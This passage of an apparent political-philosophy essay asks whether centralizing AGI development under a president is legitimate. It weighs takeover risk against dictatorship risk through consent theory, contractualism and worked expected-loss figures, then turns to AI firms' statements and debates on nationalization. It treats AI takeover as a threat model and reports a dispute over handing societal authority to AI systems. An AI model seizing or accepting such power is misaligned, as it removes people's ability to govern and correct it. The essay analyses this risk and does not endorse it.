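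Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's attempt fails at every step. Even if it succeeded, it would give the project a right to stop dangerous rivals, which is a large part of what the president wants, but not a right to endanger the people it protects. An AGI project would also have the means to go far beyond the minimal state Nozick defended.

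### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson has a more promising answer to the paralysis problem. He assumes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that other considerations can outweigh this right, and he looks for the conditions under which they do. If each risk had to benefit the person who bears it, all traffic would stop, because a stranger's driving does not benefit her. But she may be better off in a society where everyone drives, including her. She may also put up with fumes from a factory whose product she never buys, while other people put up with fumes from the factory that makes what she does buy.

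Hansson adds a requirement of fairness because a system can benefit everyone and still be plainly unjust. He describes a society in which the upper class leads a protected life while the lower class does all the dangerous jobs and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. His final proposal is therefore that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

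I think the defender's best chance is to argue that everyone shares about equally in both outcomes. If so, the lower expected loss in the worked example benefits each person, not just people on average. A farmer who asks why she should face a higher chance of dictatorship can then get an answer based on her own interests, which Hansson wants and most risk analysis cannot give.

It is harder to say whether the system would be equitable. Drivers impose roughly the same risk on each other, but the farmer can't impose a risk of dictatorship on the president. The people who control the project would be much less likely to suffer if it became a dictatorship, and a few might benefit greatly. Designers could reduce this inequality by dividing control among people with different interests, but they would have to do so before the project had a decisive advantage, because afterwards nobody could hold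 the insiders to the arrangement.

Pedestrians can also demand lower speed limits if motorists start killing too many of them, whereas nobody could renegotiate the exchange of risks with a permanent autocrat. Hansson calls his proposal preliminary, and it does not specify who should judge whether a system is equitable. If the president may judge that as well, the farmer still has no say in the risk she faces.

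### Whether people can refuse

A defender might deny that the president imposes a risk, because the total risk goes down. But a surgeon also has to ask before an operation that would improve a patient's chances, since the operation brings dangers of its own. One reason for requiring consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, is to protect patients from doctors who are overconfident and often wrong about what is good for their patients. Patients usually know better what is good for them and care about it more. That reason would not apply to a doctor who was certain to be right, as we have assumed the president is, but Estlund's point about where a doctor's right to operate comes from still would.

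Unlike surgeons, governments don't always get each person's consent before exposing them to a risk. A city that chlorinates its water protects residents from infection but may slightly raise their risk of cancer, and it doesn't ask each of them first. A resident who objects can buy bottled water, move away or vote for a different council. Someone who objects to central control of AI has far fewer options. Emigrating might not help against a ruler whose AI systems were far ahead of every other country's, and voting would not help once the ruler had stopped holding elections.

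However, nobody can opt out of an AI takeover either. If it were always wrong to impose a risk that people can't avoid, every available policy on AGI would be wrong, including doing nothing. Häggström runs into the same problem when he asks whether Altman needs his informed consent. If everyone had a veto, no project that affects many people could go ahead, and the technological progress that made societies rich would stop. Without a veto, some people would face the risk without having consented. He cites Hansson's view that anything less than a veto should not be called "informed consent", because it leaves individuals with no right to opt out.

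He concludes that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't suit decisions on this scale, but that the companies still need democratic consent from the population. For that he wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters are well informed about it, and in August 2025 he found that neither condition was met. He adds that the companies would need consent even without a risk of extinction, because if they succeed they will transform the labour market and the rest of society.

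That argument applies to a government project at least as much as to a company. But Häggström has replaced the consent of each person with the consent of a majority. A patient who refuses an operation doesn't have it, whereas a farmer who votes against central control and loses will live with it anyway. She gets a say in the decision, but we need a reason why that should be enough when the result may be permanent.

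### Decker's case that extinction is nothing special

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the essayist Nicholas Decker argues that we worry too much about these risks. He says that we are all going to die anyway and that only AGI could plausibly prevent it, so extinction would only change the timing of deaths that were already going to happen. He accepts that some safety work is worthwhile, but if the choice were between stopping AI entirely and developing AGI with a substantial risk of extinction, he would develop it.

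He also uses the paralysis problem against people who object on grounds of rights. We might kill someone by driving to work or by giving them the flu when we talk to them, so it can't always be wrong to risk other people's deaths. He then claims that anyone who argues about how much risk is too much has accepted consequentialism, the view that only results matter. This does not follow, because a person can care about the size of a risk and about other things too. Hansson, for example, allows driving but also cares about who bears a risk, who gains from it and whether the exchange is fair.

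It makes a great difference to a child whether she dies this year or in eighty years, even though she will die eventually either way. We don't excuse a murderer because his victim would have died someday. The essay relies on the preferences of people now alive, and a commenter argued that if those are what matter, bringing forward these people's deaths is a very big deal.

Decker argues more convincingly that people alive today would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Many might, particularly the old or ill. The next section discusses whether such hypothetical consent can justify anything. Even if it can, Decker's argument does not cover people who would refuse. If nine of the ten patients on a ward would accept a dangerous treatment, a doctor still may not give it to the tenth, who would refuse it.

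Decker's argument also barely addresses autocracy. He believes that death doesn't harm the dead, since they experience nothing. But the subjects of a dictatorship would be alive to suffer under it, and for longer if AGI also made them immortal. So someone who agreed with Decker about death should worry relatively less about takeover and more about permanent dictatorship, which is a reason to be more cautious about central control.

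### Does using AI amount to agreeing?

In a 2024 essay for Vox, the journalist Sigal Samuel rejected the claim that people have already consented to the risk by choosing to use AI products. Consent in medicine requires that patients be capable of deciding, receive and understand the relevant information, and choose freely. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a letter has usually heard little about the chance of takeover and even less about the chance of dictatorship. Many people also use AI because their employer expects it. And agreeing to something does not mean agreeing to everything that may come of it, just as a patient who agrees to a blood test has not agreed to an operation.

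A defender could instead appeal to tacit consent, which people give through their actions. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke says that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws while doing so, even if they only lodge there for a week or travel on the highway. This kind of consent seems much easier to obtain than the consent a doctor needs from a patient. If using a road can commit a traveller to obey the law, perhaps using an AI system can commit a user to accept the risks of developing it.

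Hume argued in his essay "Of the Original Contract" that a poor peasant can't seriously choose to leave his country if he speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. He compared this to saying that a man carried on board a ship while asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. Hume's point was that staying isn't consent when leaving is so hard. For conduct to count as consent, people also need to know that others will take it that way.

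Someone can stop using AI far more easily than Hume's peasant could emigrate, but they would lose the benefits without escaping the risk. Locke's traveller can at least leave the road and the territory, whereas an AI takeover or a worldwide dictatorship would affect people just as much if they had never opened a chatbot. Continuing to use AI therefore tells us almost nothing about whether someone accepts the danger.

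Even a well-informed user of AI can consent to its risks only for herself. Someone who goes to a crowded bar during an epidemic may accept the risk of catching the disease, but she can't accept it for the people she meets the next day. Many of the people whom AI might harm don't use it, and some are too young to, so other people's use of it doesn't count as their consent.

Using today's AI products would be particularly poor evidence of consent to central control. Customers choose among competing companies, and the president proposes to close most of them or merge them into a single project. If paying for a company's product shows support for anything beyond the product, it is more likely support for the company's continued existence.

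## Would people agree to it if they were asked under fair conditions?

A defender of central control can admit that nobody has agreed to the risk and still argue that people would agree if they were asked fairly. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, meaning agreement that people would give under stated conditions. Decker relied on a loose version of it when he claimed that people alive today would accept some risk of death for a chance of immortality.

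Political philosophers set stricter conditions. As *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (Stark, 2000) describes the method, they imagine idealized people choosing rules to live by, in a situation designed to keep irrelevant influences out of the choice, and count a rule as justified if those people would choose it. In some theories, such as Thomas Hobbes's, the choosers differ from us only in being more rational and better informed. John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon also build moral requirements into the situation, for instance that nobody may coerce anybody else. The figures from the worked example give different results depending on who is choosing.

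### Hobbes's bargain for safety

Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a government would live in constant fear of violent death. He thought they would do best to agree with one another to give up the right to govern themselves and hand it to a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace. He wanted the sovereign's power to be nearly absolute, because subjects who could overrule it would have nobody to settle their quarrels. He knew such a ruler might treat them badly, but he thought civil war was worse.

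Competing AI developers are in a similar position to Hobbes's people, since all of them might be safer if they slowed down together but none can trust the others to do it. The figures also support Hobbes's bargain if takeover means death and people care only about staying alive. Under those assumptions, central control is safer even if a lasting autocracy were certain to kill all its subjects, because the combined risk of takeover and autocracy is still slightly lower.

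Locke thought it foolish to accept an absolute ruler in exchange for protection. He compared it to people protecting themselves from polecats and foxes by putting themselves in the power of lions. Hobbes argued that a monarch has good reason to look after his subjects because his wealth and strength come from theirs. But a ruler whose AI systems produced the wealth and did the fighting would lose little if his subjects were poor and weak, so Hobbes's bargain is much worse for people who make it with the owner of a superintelligence.

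### Choosing from behind a veil

Hobbes's people know who they are, so the strong can hold out for better terms. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi removed that advantage by imagining a chooser who has an equal chance of being anyone affected. He argued that a rational person in this position would choose whatever gave people the highest average expected wellbeing.

In the worked example, Harsanyi's chooser makes the same expected-value calculation. If lasting autocracy is *d* times as bad as takeover, the chooser accepts central control as long as *d* is below 0.04 / 0.03, or about 1.33.

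This won't persuade anyone who doubts that the calculation confers a right to decide, but it does raise the question of whose view of autocracy goes into *d*. Harsanyi's chooser must imagine having other people's preferences as well as their circumstances. Suppose 70% of people think lasting autocracy is half as bad as takeover. If the other 30% think it is twice as bad as takeover, the average is 0.95 and she accepts. If they think it is four times as bad, the average is 1.55 and she refuses. So a minority with strong enough feelings can reverse the result, and nobody has a reliable way to measure those feelings on a common scale.

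In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing behind a "veil of ignorance." They don't know their place in society, their talents or their idea of a good life, and they have no basis for estimating how likely they are to end up in any particular position. He thought they would use the maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Maximin doesn't favor either competition or central control, because takeover and autocracy are possible under both and the rule ignores how likely they are. This holds whichever outcome is worse, and comparing the second-worst outcomes doesn't break the tie. Rawls probably wouldn't have recommended the rule here anyway. He thought it made sense when the cautious option guaranteed people a minimum they could be content with, and neither arrangement does.

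Rawls also gave basic liberties priority over economic gains. This priority does not by itself rule out centralizing AI control at some risk of dictatorship, because the gain is safety rather than wealth, and people who die lose their liberties too.

The choice therefore depends on how people rank death against subjection, and the veil doesn't help them do that. Rawls's chooser can't know whether she would rather die than live under a dictator, because the veil hides such convictions. Harsanyi's chooser can average everyone's rankings, but only after someone has found out what they are.

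Nearly all subjects of real dictatorships would rather go on living than die, which is weak evidence that most people would put *d* below 1 for an ordinary dictatorship. Some dissidents have risked death to overthrow one, but a person who accepts a small chance of being shot for a good chance of freedom may still think death much worse than subjection. Past dissidents could also hope that the regime would end. Someone facing centuries under a cruel ruler with no hope of change might reasonably put *d* well above 1.33.

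### Scanlon's test

Harsanyi's chooser would accept a plan that ruins a few people if enough others gain a little. Scanlon developed contractualism partly to avoid this. On his view, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, an essay from Rethink Priorities, a research organization that compares charitable causes, explains the test with one of his examples. Jones, a technician, is getting painful electric shocks in the transmitter room during the World Cup final, and freeing him would interrupt the broadcast for ten minutes. Millions of viewers would be annoyed, but their complaints can't be added together. No single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as Jones's, so we must free him.

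This removes a common argument for reducing extinction risk, that billions of lives are at stake. Rethink Priorities concludes that a contractualist donor should generally prefer to pay for mosquito nets, because a tiny cut in extinction risk does almost nothing for any one person. In the worked example, though, each person's chance of being killed in a takeover falls by four percentage points, which is far more than a mosquito net does for the average person who sleeps under one. A contractualist therefore has to take the benefit seriously even without adding it up across people.

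If everyone faces the same risks and autocracy is half as bad as takeover, each person gains 0.025 from central control and nobody has a good reason to reject it. Someone who thinks autocracy is four times as bad as takeover would expect to lose 0.08. The defender could dismiss this person's objection as unusual, since Scanlon wants objections to rest on reasons that people generally have in a given situation and would give less weight to one person's unusual preferences. That seems too quick to me, because people generally have reason not to want to live under a dictator.

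### Prospects beforehand and outcomes afterwards

So far we have compared people's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out, which contractualists call judging ex ante. Judging ex post means comparing how people actually end up. The best-known defence of the ex ante view is Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would certainly save them all but leave each with a permanent limp. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of perfect health and a 0.1% chance of dying.

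Ex ante, the second vaccine is better for every child. But about 1,000 children will die if we use it, and a child who dies has a much stronger complaint than one who limps, so someone who judges ex post has to choose the first vaccine. James (2012) argues in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* that if actual outcomes can ground objections, it becomes hard to justify the risks that most public policy creates, but if only prospects count, it is unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He still recommends the ex ante view.

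Suikkanen argues in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that the ex ante view gives weight to irrelevant facts about people's identity. On that view, if a genetic test identified the 1,000 children the second vaccine would fail to protect, they would have a decisive objection to it, although the same number would die without the test. He adds that the view permits objectionable rules. A standard example is a rule that lets doctors kidnap a few people for lethal experiments, which might raise everyone's chance of survival if the experiments led to enough cures.

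Frick replies that we have to be able to justify each stage of carrying out a rule, and nobody could justify the kidnapping to the victim when the doctors come for him. The same reply applies to a would-be dictator who claims his subjects accepted him when they accepted the project's risks. He would still have to justify seizing power at the time he did it, whatever they would have agreed to beforehand.

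The two views differ less about AI takeover than about vaccines. If we use the second vaccine, some children will almost certainly die. But a takeover that killed people would probably kill everyone, so the chance that it kills somebody is about the same as each person's own chance of dying. If we discount ex post complaints by how likely they are to arise, both views give the same answer.

The ex ante and ex post views give different answers about a dictatorship that picks its victims. Suppose it would persecute a tenth of the population so cruelly that their loss is 3.2, while the rest live fairly normal lives and lose 0.2. The average loss is still 0.5. As long as nobody can tell who the victims would be, everyone expects to gain 0.025 from central control, and nobody can object ex ante. Ex post, each victim is 0.056 worse off under central control (0.03 × 3.2 − 0.04) and everyone else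 is 0.034 better off, so the victims have the stronger complaint. Members of an already unpopular minority might guess that they would be the victims, and then they could object ex ante too. It would be odd if the project were permissible only because the dictator had not yet chosen his victims.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view also can't explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should get compensation. The ex ante view would likewise give the subject of a dictatorship no complaint against the project's founders if her prospects had looked good when they started the project. Suikkanen proposes a compromise that compares people's objections by both the harm they actually suffer and the risks they have to live under. A higher chance of dictatorship would then be a burden even if no dictatorship ever came.

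### Two groups with different prospects

The worked example assumed that everyone faces the same risks, but an AGI project would probably be more dangerous to some people than to others. Courts, elections and friends inside the project might protect citizens of the country that runs it. People with such protection are insiders here, and everyone else is an outsider. Suppose the chance of living under a lasting autocracy rises by three percentage points for insiders, as before, but by ten for outsiders.

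| | Insiders | Outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in the chance of takeover | 4 points | 4 points |
| Rise in the chance of living under lasting autocracy | 3 points | 10 points |
| Net effect, with autocracy half as bad as takeover | 0.04 − 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.025 gain | 0.04 − 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.01 loss |

Outsiders now have a reason to reject central control that insiders lack. If insiders make up more than about 29% of the population, the average person gains, so Harsanyi's chooser still accepts the project, even though outsiders may be the majority and may all be worse off. For Scanlon, the size of the groups doesn't settle whether the project is acceptable.

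But insiders can point out that they would lose 0.025 if the project did not go ahead, while outsiders would lose only 0.01 if it did. If these were the only two options, the insiders might have the better claim.

The outsiders' best reply is that a different version of the project could leave everyone better off. On these figures they break even when their risk of autocracy rises by eight points, so a version that held the rise to six would leave them 0.01 better off. Insiders might have to give up some control over the project, or some of its speed, but they could still gain. The outsiders can therefore reasonably reject the version that leaves them worse off. They can also object to the relationship itself, because the project would sacrifice their freedom for other people's safety without giving them a say. Foreigners may have legal claims too, but this objection would apply equally to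 people inside the country that runs the project who have no influence there.

### What hypothetical agreement can do

If a project passed all these tests, the president could tell the farmer that she would have agreed to it under fair conditions. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin answered this kind of argument in a criticism of Rawls, where he wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". The reasons you would have agreed to a rule may also be good reasons for imposing it on you, but your hypothetical agreement isn't a further reason.

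*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) sets out a stricter version of this argument before looking for a way around it. If central control is legitimate because people would consent to it, and they would consent because it makes them safer, then it seems to be legitimate because it makes them safer. Consent would then add nothing to the justification, which would again rest on the safety calculation alone.

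Stark thinks this misunderstands theories like Rawls's. On her reading, the fact that people would choose Rawls's principles under fair conditions is what makes those principles just, so we can't take the choice out of the argument. The two-group example gives her some support, since asking what each person could accept draws attention to a loss that the average hides.

But Stark agrees with Dworkin about enforcement. If someone weeds your garden without asking, the fact that you would have agreed to pay him $25 doesn't entitle him to make you pay. She concludes that hypothetical consent can show that a principle is justified, and so give people a reason to follow it willingly, but that it doesn't entitle anyone to force them. She calls such principles legitimate, though Simmons would call them only justified. On her view, then, hypothetical consent would not be enough to authorize central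 control of AI, which depends on force.

The defender therefore needs some other reason why people must obey. Rawls himself relied on a natural duty to support just institutions that already exist and apply to us. No central AI project exists, so this duty doesn't settle whether the president may create one. Rawls thought we should also help to establish new just institutions when doing so requires little sacrifice, but accepting a higher chance of permanent dictatorship is not a small sacrifice.

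Enoch gives hypothetical consent a larger role in medicine. Doctors may give an unconscious patient a blood transfusion if she would have agreed to it, but there is a serious objection to giving one to an unconscious Christian Scientist who would have refused on religious grounds. He explains this by separating two reasons for caring about autonomy. One is that people's lives should fit their deepest commitments, which he calls nonalienation, and doctors can respect those commitments even when the patient can't speak. The other is sovereignty, or having the last say over certain things. If he asks for the salt at dinner and his daughter withholds it for the sake of his health, she doesn't threaten any deep commitment of his, but she overrides a decision that is his to make, whatever he would have decided under other conditions.

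He thinks political authority is largely a matter of sovereignty, so he calls attempts to base it on hypothetical consent "hopeless". A dictatorship that suited all its subjects' deepest commitments would have something in its favour, but it would still be a dictatorship. The president is in a similar position to the daughter, because the public is awake and can answer for itself.

The comparison is not exact, because nobody has the last say over a national policy as a diner does over his own salt. The farmer has one vote among millions. The defender could ask what she would lose if the president skipped a vote he was certain to win. One answer is that he can't be so certain, given how much people may disagree about autocracy, and that if he were, he would lose little by holding the vote unless time was very short.

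Another of Enoch's examples helps the defender more. You are about to step onto an unstable bridge, and I can't warn you because we don't share a language. I may hold you back despite your objection because you would agree if you knew about the bridge. In the same way, a president might stop an AI company from training a dangerous model while he explains the danger. But I may hold you back only until an interpreter can explain the danger, so the example supports a pause much better than a permanent monopoly.

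### People not yet born

Nobody can ask people who have not been born, so hypothetical consent is the only kind they can give. They matter here because most subjects of a lasting autocracy would be born after it began. Rawls gave the first systematic account of what justice requires us to do for future people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*. But the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in her Oxford thesis *What we owe to future people*, finds no plausible way to include them behind his veil of ignorance. In the case of AI takeover, if we include only people who will exist, we have already assumed that humanity survives, and if we include everyone who might exist, most of the choosers will never be born.

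The non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous, also arises here. A policy as large as central control would change who meets whom, and so who is born. A woman born under the resulting dictatorship could not complain that the project had made her worse off, because without it she would never have existed. Finneron-Burns argues that Scanlon's contractualism avoids this problem. Scanlon's test is based on what someone in a given position could object to, and somebody will be in the position of living under the dictatorship, whoever she turns out to be.

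On this approach, future people have more reason to object to autocracy than to extinction, because people born under a dictatorship can object to it, but people who are never born can't object to anything. Finneron-Burns thinks contractualists can object to extinction because of the suffering, death and distress it would cause existing people, but not because it would prevent others from being born.

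That makes a large difference to the example if we assume that takeover means extinction. People are born later only if there is no takeover, so on this view they gain nothing from a lower chance of it. Their chance of living under autocracy is 0.02 / 0.90, or about 2.2%, with competing developers, and 0.05 / 0.94, or about 5.3%, under central control. If autocracy is half as bad as takeover, central control makes each of them worse off by about 0.015, which is less than the 0.025 that each person alive today would lose without it. But if autocracy is more than about two-thirds as bad as takeover, the future people have the stronger objection. When we counted only people alive now, autocracy had to be more than 1.33 times as bad as takeover for them to refuse central control.

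The result would be very different if possible people had a claim to be born, because the lower chance of takeover would then benefit them too. A utilitarian who added up all the lives that extinction would prevent might accept almost any risk of dictatorship to avoid extinction. Contractualists can't add up different people's claims like that. As Rethink Priorities points out, any particular future person has only a tiny chance of existing, so any claim she has to be born is tiny too.

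## Is leaving AI to competing companies any more legitimate?

A defender of central control may be unable to show that the farmer agreed to it, or would have agreed under fair conditions. But she never agreed to the present arrangement either. In the worked example, competing developers expose her, without asking her, to a 10% chance of AI takeover and a 2% chance of lasting autocracy. She will go on facing those risks if the president does nothing.

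The defender of central control replies that leaving AI to competing companies isn't authorized either, so lack of authorization can't count against central control alone. On this view, neither arrangement is a neutral baseline that needs no justification, so we have to choose on other grounds, and central control has the lower expected loss. This is the defender's strongest reply so far, because the defender can make it while granting that authorization matters and that a calculation can't supply it. It fails only if the two arrangements need different amounts of authorization, or if there are other options.

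### What the companies concede

On *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied, as Rogelberg reported in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (2025). He had just said that he was uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and that this was one reason he favoured regulation. Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their systems for safety, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, so the companies largely policed themselves.

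In an earlier statement, *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI called for people around the world to decide democratically on the limits of AI systems, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design a way for them to do so.

Nobody elected the companies building AI, just as nobody elected the inventors of the telephone. Hardly anyone thinks the telephone's inventors needed an election, but some of the people building AI think it might kill people who don't use it, which the telephone was never likely to do.

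The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in his newsletter, Obsolete, that Amodei's calls for democratic governance leave out the most important decision, which is whether to build AGI at all. He thinks a democratic process would start with that question, and that Amodei has already answered it for everyone else. Anthropic once brought together about 1,000 Americans to help revise the document that sets out how its AI should behave, but Lovely compares this to market research because the company decides what to do with the answers.

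In September 2026, CBS asked Amodei whether he would give up the technology to the government. He replied that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could, and that he would prefer some kind of joint governance by democratically elected governments, which would be "the work of years". But he has also written that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027. If he is right about both, the technology could arrive before anyone has the authority to govern it.

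Lovely is confident that the public would vote against building AGI, but he gives no evidence for this here. His point about the order of the decisions holds without that prediction. Amodei could correctly answer that if Anthropic stopped, its rivals would go on and there would still be no vote, but that doesn't give Anthropic a mandate. Lovely's point also applies to the president, since a vote on who should build AGI assumes that somebody will.

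### Handing decisions to AI systems

In late November 2026 the companies began arguing publicly about whether people should eventually hand authority to AI systems themselves. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, give superintelligent systems authority over some decisions. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman has said he wants people to have agency over the future.

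Amodei denied the same day that he wanted this. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could ever justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). In his full statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in his newsletter, thezvi, Amodei goes back to the Greeks and Romans and says that advocates of autocracy have always claimed it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He says this would not justify autocracy even if it were true, and he thinks the same reasoning rules out government by AI.

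That is roughly the legitimacy objection, made by the head of a leading AI company. Taken literally, it also rules out imposing central control for the sake of security. Its implications for Anthropic are less clear, but if safety can't make up for a lack of legitimacy, the company can't justify exposing everyone to risk by arguing that more careless companies would otherwise take the lead.

The whole dispute warrants caution because Mills relies on unnamed sources, the companies are competitors, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time only a week earlier. Her report also mentions an old Anthropic slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it had full corporate approval. He finds Amodei's denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

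Amodei distinguishes governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he thinks AI should often do more. Lovely makes a similar distinction. If robot surgeons became much better than human ones, a patient might reasonably choose a robot, but that is different from a few technologists permanently making such choices for everyone.

A handover to AI may happen without anyone deciding on it. A company that lets AI do more of its work will tend to outcompete one that doesn't, and the same goes for armies. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Anthropic told investors that Claude, its AI system, wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September and that each version speeds up work on the next. Mowshowitz thinks that AI companies know people don't want a handover but have no better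 plan, and that every alternative is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. If he is right, competition could cause a transfer of power at least as large as the president's without anyone asking the public.

### Coercion and liberty

One possible difference between the two arrangements is that only the president would give orders. He would forbid other developers to train the most capable models and use force if they persisted, and for that he needs a right to command. A company that hires engineers, buys chips and trains a model is using the same liberty that allows anyone to open a shop, so it needs only to respect other people's rights, as drivers and factory owners must.

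This difference is real, but it matters mainly to the developers. Under both arrangements, other people choose the risks the farmer will live with. The companies' liberty also has limits, and the dispute is over whether it extends to training a system that might kill everyone.

The government also helps maintain the present course, because its police and courts protect the companies' data centres and model weights, by force if necessary. Abhishek Sharma and Monalisa, writing in the Indian Express, argue that companies now build many of the systems governments use to do their work, including in defence, policing and immigration. They see this as a growing fusion of public and private power.

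The government also intervenes in what the companies do. According to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* blames legislators for failing to write clear rules and leaving such decisions to the White House.

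A government that can take a model offline at short notice bears some responsibility for the models it leaves running. That doesn't mean it has authorized them, because governments tolerate many things they have never approved. Even if an elected government's tolerance were enough to authorize the companies, an explicit decision by the same government should be enough to authorize central control. So the companies can't use that tolerance to show that their position is more legitimate than the president's.

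### Creating a risk and failing to prevent one

Many people think it is worse to do harm than to allow it. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined rescuers hurrying to save five people from the tide. It is permissible for them to leave one person elsewhere to die. But if that person is trapped on the road, it is wrong to drive over him to reach the five, even though one person dies in either case.

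An objector earlier applied this distinction to the president, who only allows the risk of takeover but would himself create the extra risk of autocracy. We can include the distinction in the worked example by giving more weight to expected losses that he creates. Central control removes 0.04 of expected loss from takeover and adds 0.015 from autocracy, so he should still centralize unless losses he creates count more than about 2.7 times as much as losses he allows.

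But that calculation understates the harm he would cause, because a president who takes charge of AI development also becomes responsible for the project's own 6% chance of takeover. He would be causing an expected loss of 0.085 instead of allowing one of 0.11. On these figures, anyone who thinks doing harm is more than about 1.3 times as bad as allowing it should reject central control.

None of this excuses the companies, which are themselves creating the risk of takeover. Each can say that stopping alone would be pointless, and Sharma and Monalisa describe the result as a race in which every participant can feel that it is acting responsibly even though the race as a whole is irresponsible.

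The distinction is less convincing for a president, who has a duty to protect the public. That duty gives the president a reason to halt reckless training runs, but he needs a separate argument for continuing them under his own control.

### Dispersed power and the chance to correct mistakes

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, defends dispersed power in *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026). He thinks that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, including a government, a safety-conscious company or a well-behaved AI. He credits the success of the United States to checks and balances, since its presidents have not all been saints or geniuses. He adds that governments have often cited threats to justify taking away people's freedoms. Some of the threats were real, such as Soviet spying in the McCarthy period, but he thinks that in hindsight the loss of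 freedom was not worth it.

When power is dispersed, people can leave a company that behaves badly. A country with competing companies can also centralize later, but one that has centralized may be unable to go back, which is a good reason not to hurry.

But rivals can correct only some mistakes. Competition protects people fairly well against one company's abuse of power, though it doesn't protect them once any company has lost control of a sufficiently capable system. An AI takeover would be as permanent as a lasting autocracy, so the fear of irreversible mistakes isn't by itself a reason to leave AI to competing companies.

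Power is also less dispersed now than the argument requires. In September 2026 David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly on the most advanced AI, as Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reports. Barak worries that the concentration of power could be the "default path", because better systems need ever more computing power, which few organizations can afford. If competition had a 5% chance of ending in lasting rule by one company's leaders, rather than the 2% in the worked example, central control would not increase the risk of autocracy. Citizens can at least vote a government out, as Sharma and Monalisa note, but they can neither see nor influence companies' most important decisions.

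### Markets, public ownership and voting

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, opposes both "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns the companies, and "soft" versions, in which it takes shares or a portion of the profits. His *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) responds to proposals from both sides of American politics. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials had reportedly discussed taking stakes in them. Thierer argues that markets discover which ideas work, and that under public ownership officials would decide instead which firms and technical approaches deserve support. He also fears that government control would threaten free speech, and would rather address the risks of AI through broad taxes and regulations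 that apply generally.

His worry about speech and freedom belongs in any estimate of autocracy risk. The loss of innovation is unlikely to concern someone who thinks AI might kill everyone, because they may want development to slow down.

Spencer Ackerman's case for nationalization rests on who controls the companies. After some readers mistook his October 2026 column for a bailout proposal, he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He calls AI a "sovereignty question" that the people must win, and suggests using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. He cites Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also attacks a bill that Anthropic supports, because, by his account, it would let regulators block a model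 only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage.

Ackerman is right that who rules still matters when the rulers are private. But a president who seized the companies under an existing law would give control of them to the executive branch, which is not obviously the same as giving it to the people. Public ownership would take power from the private owners, but it wouldn't show that anyone had agreed to the risks.

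A columnist in Townhall (2026), a conservative outlet, answers Cooper's question by saying that nobody elected Amodei and nobody should have. The columnist argues that voters are fearful and can't foresee the future, so a society that voted on every invention would stop inventing. Companies instead answer to customers, who reward useful products and punish bad risks, and to a government that regulates the effects of what they build. Like this objection, the columnist separates legitimacy from competence, arguing that democracy's virtue is that it lets people consent to power and remove it, and that democracy belongs where consent matters most, in deciding who holds power and how much.

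That is a good argument against holding referendums on telephones or better search engines. For AGI, it supports the opposite conclusion, because a technology that could let a few people rule without limits affects who holds power and how much. Customers can't replace voters here either. They can punish a company for a bad product, but the farmer may not be a customer, and nobody can switch to a competitor after a takeover.

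### The options in between

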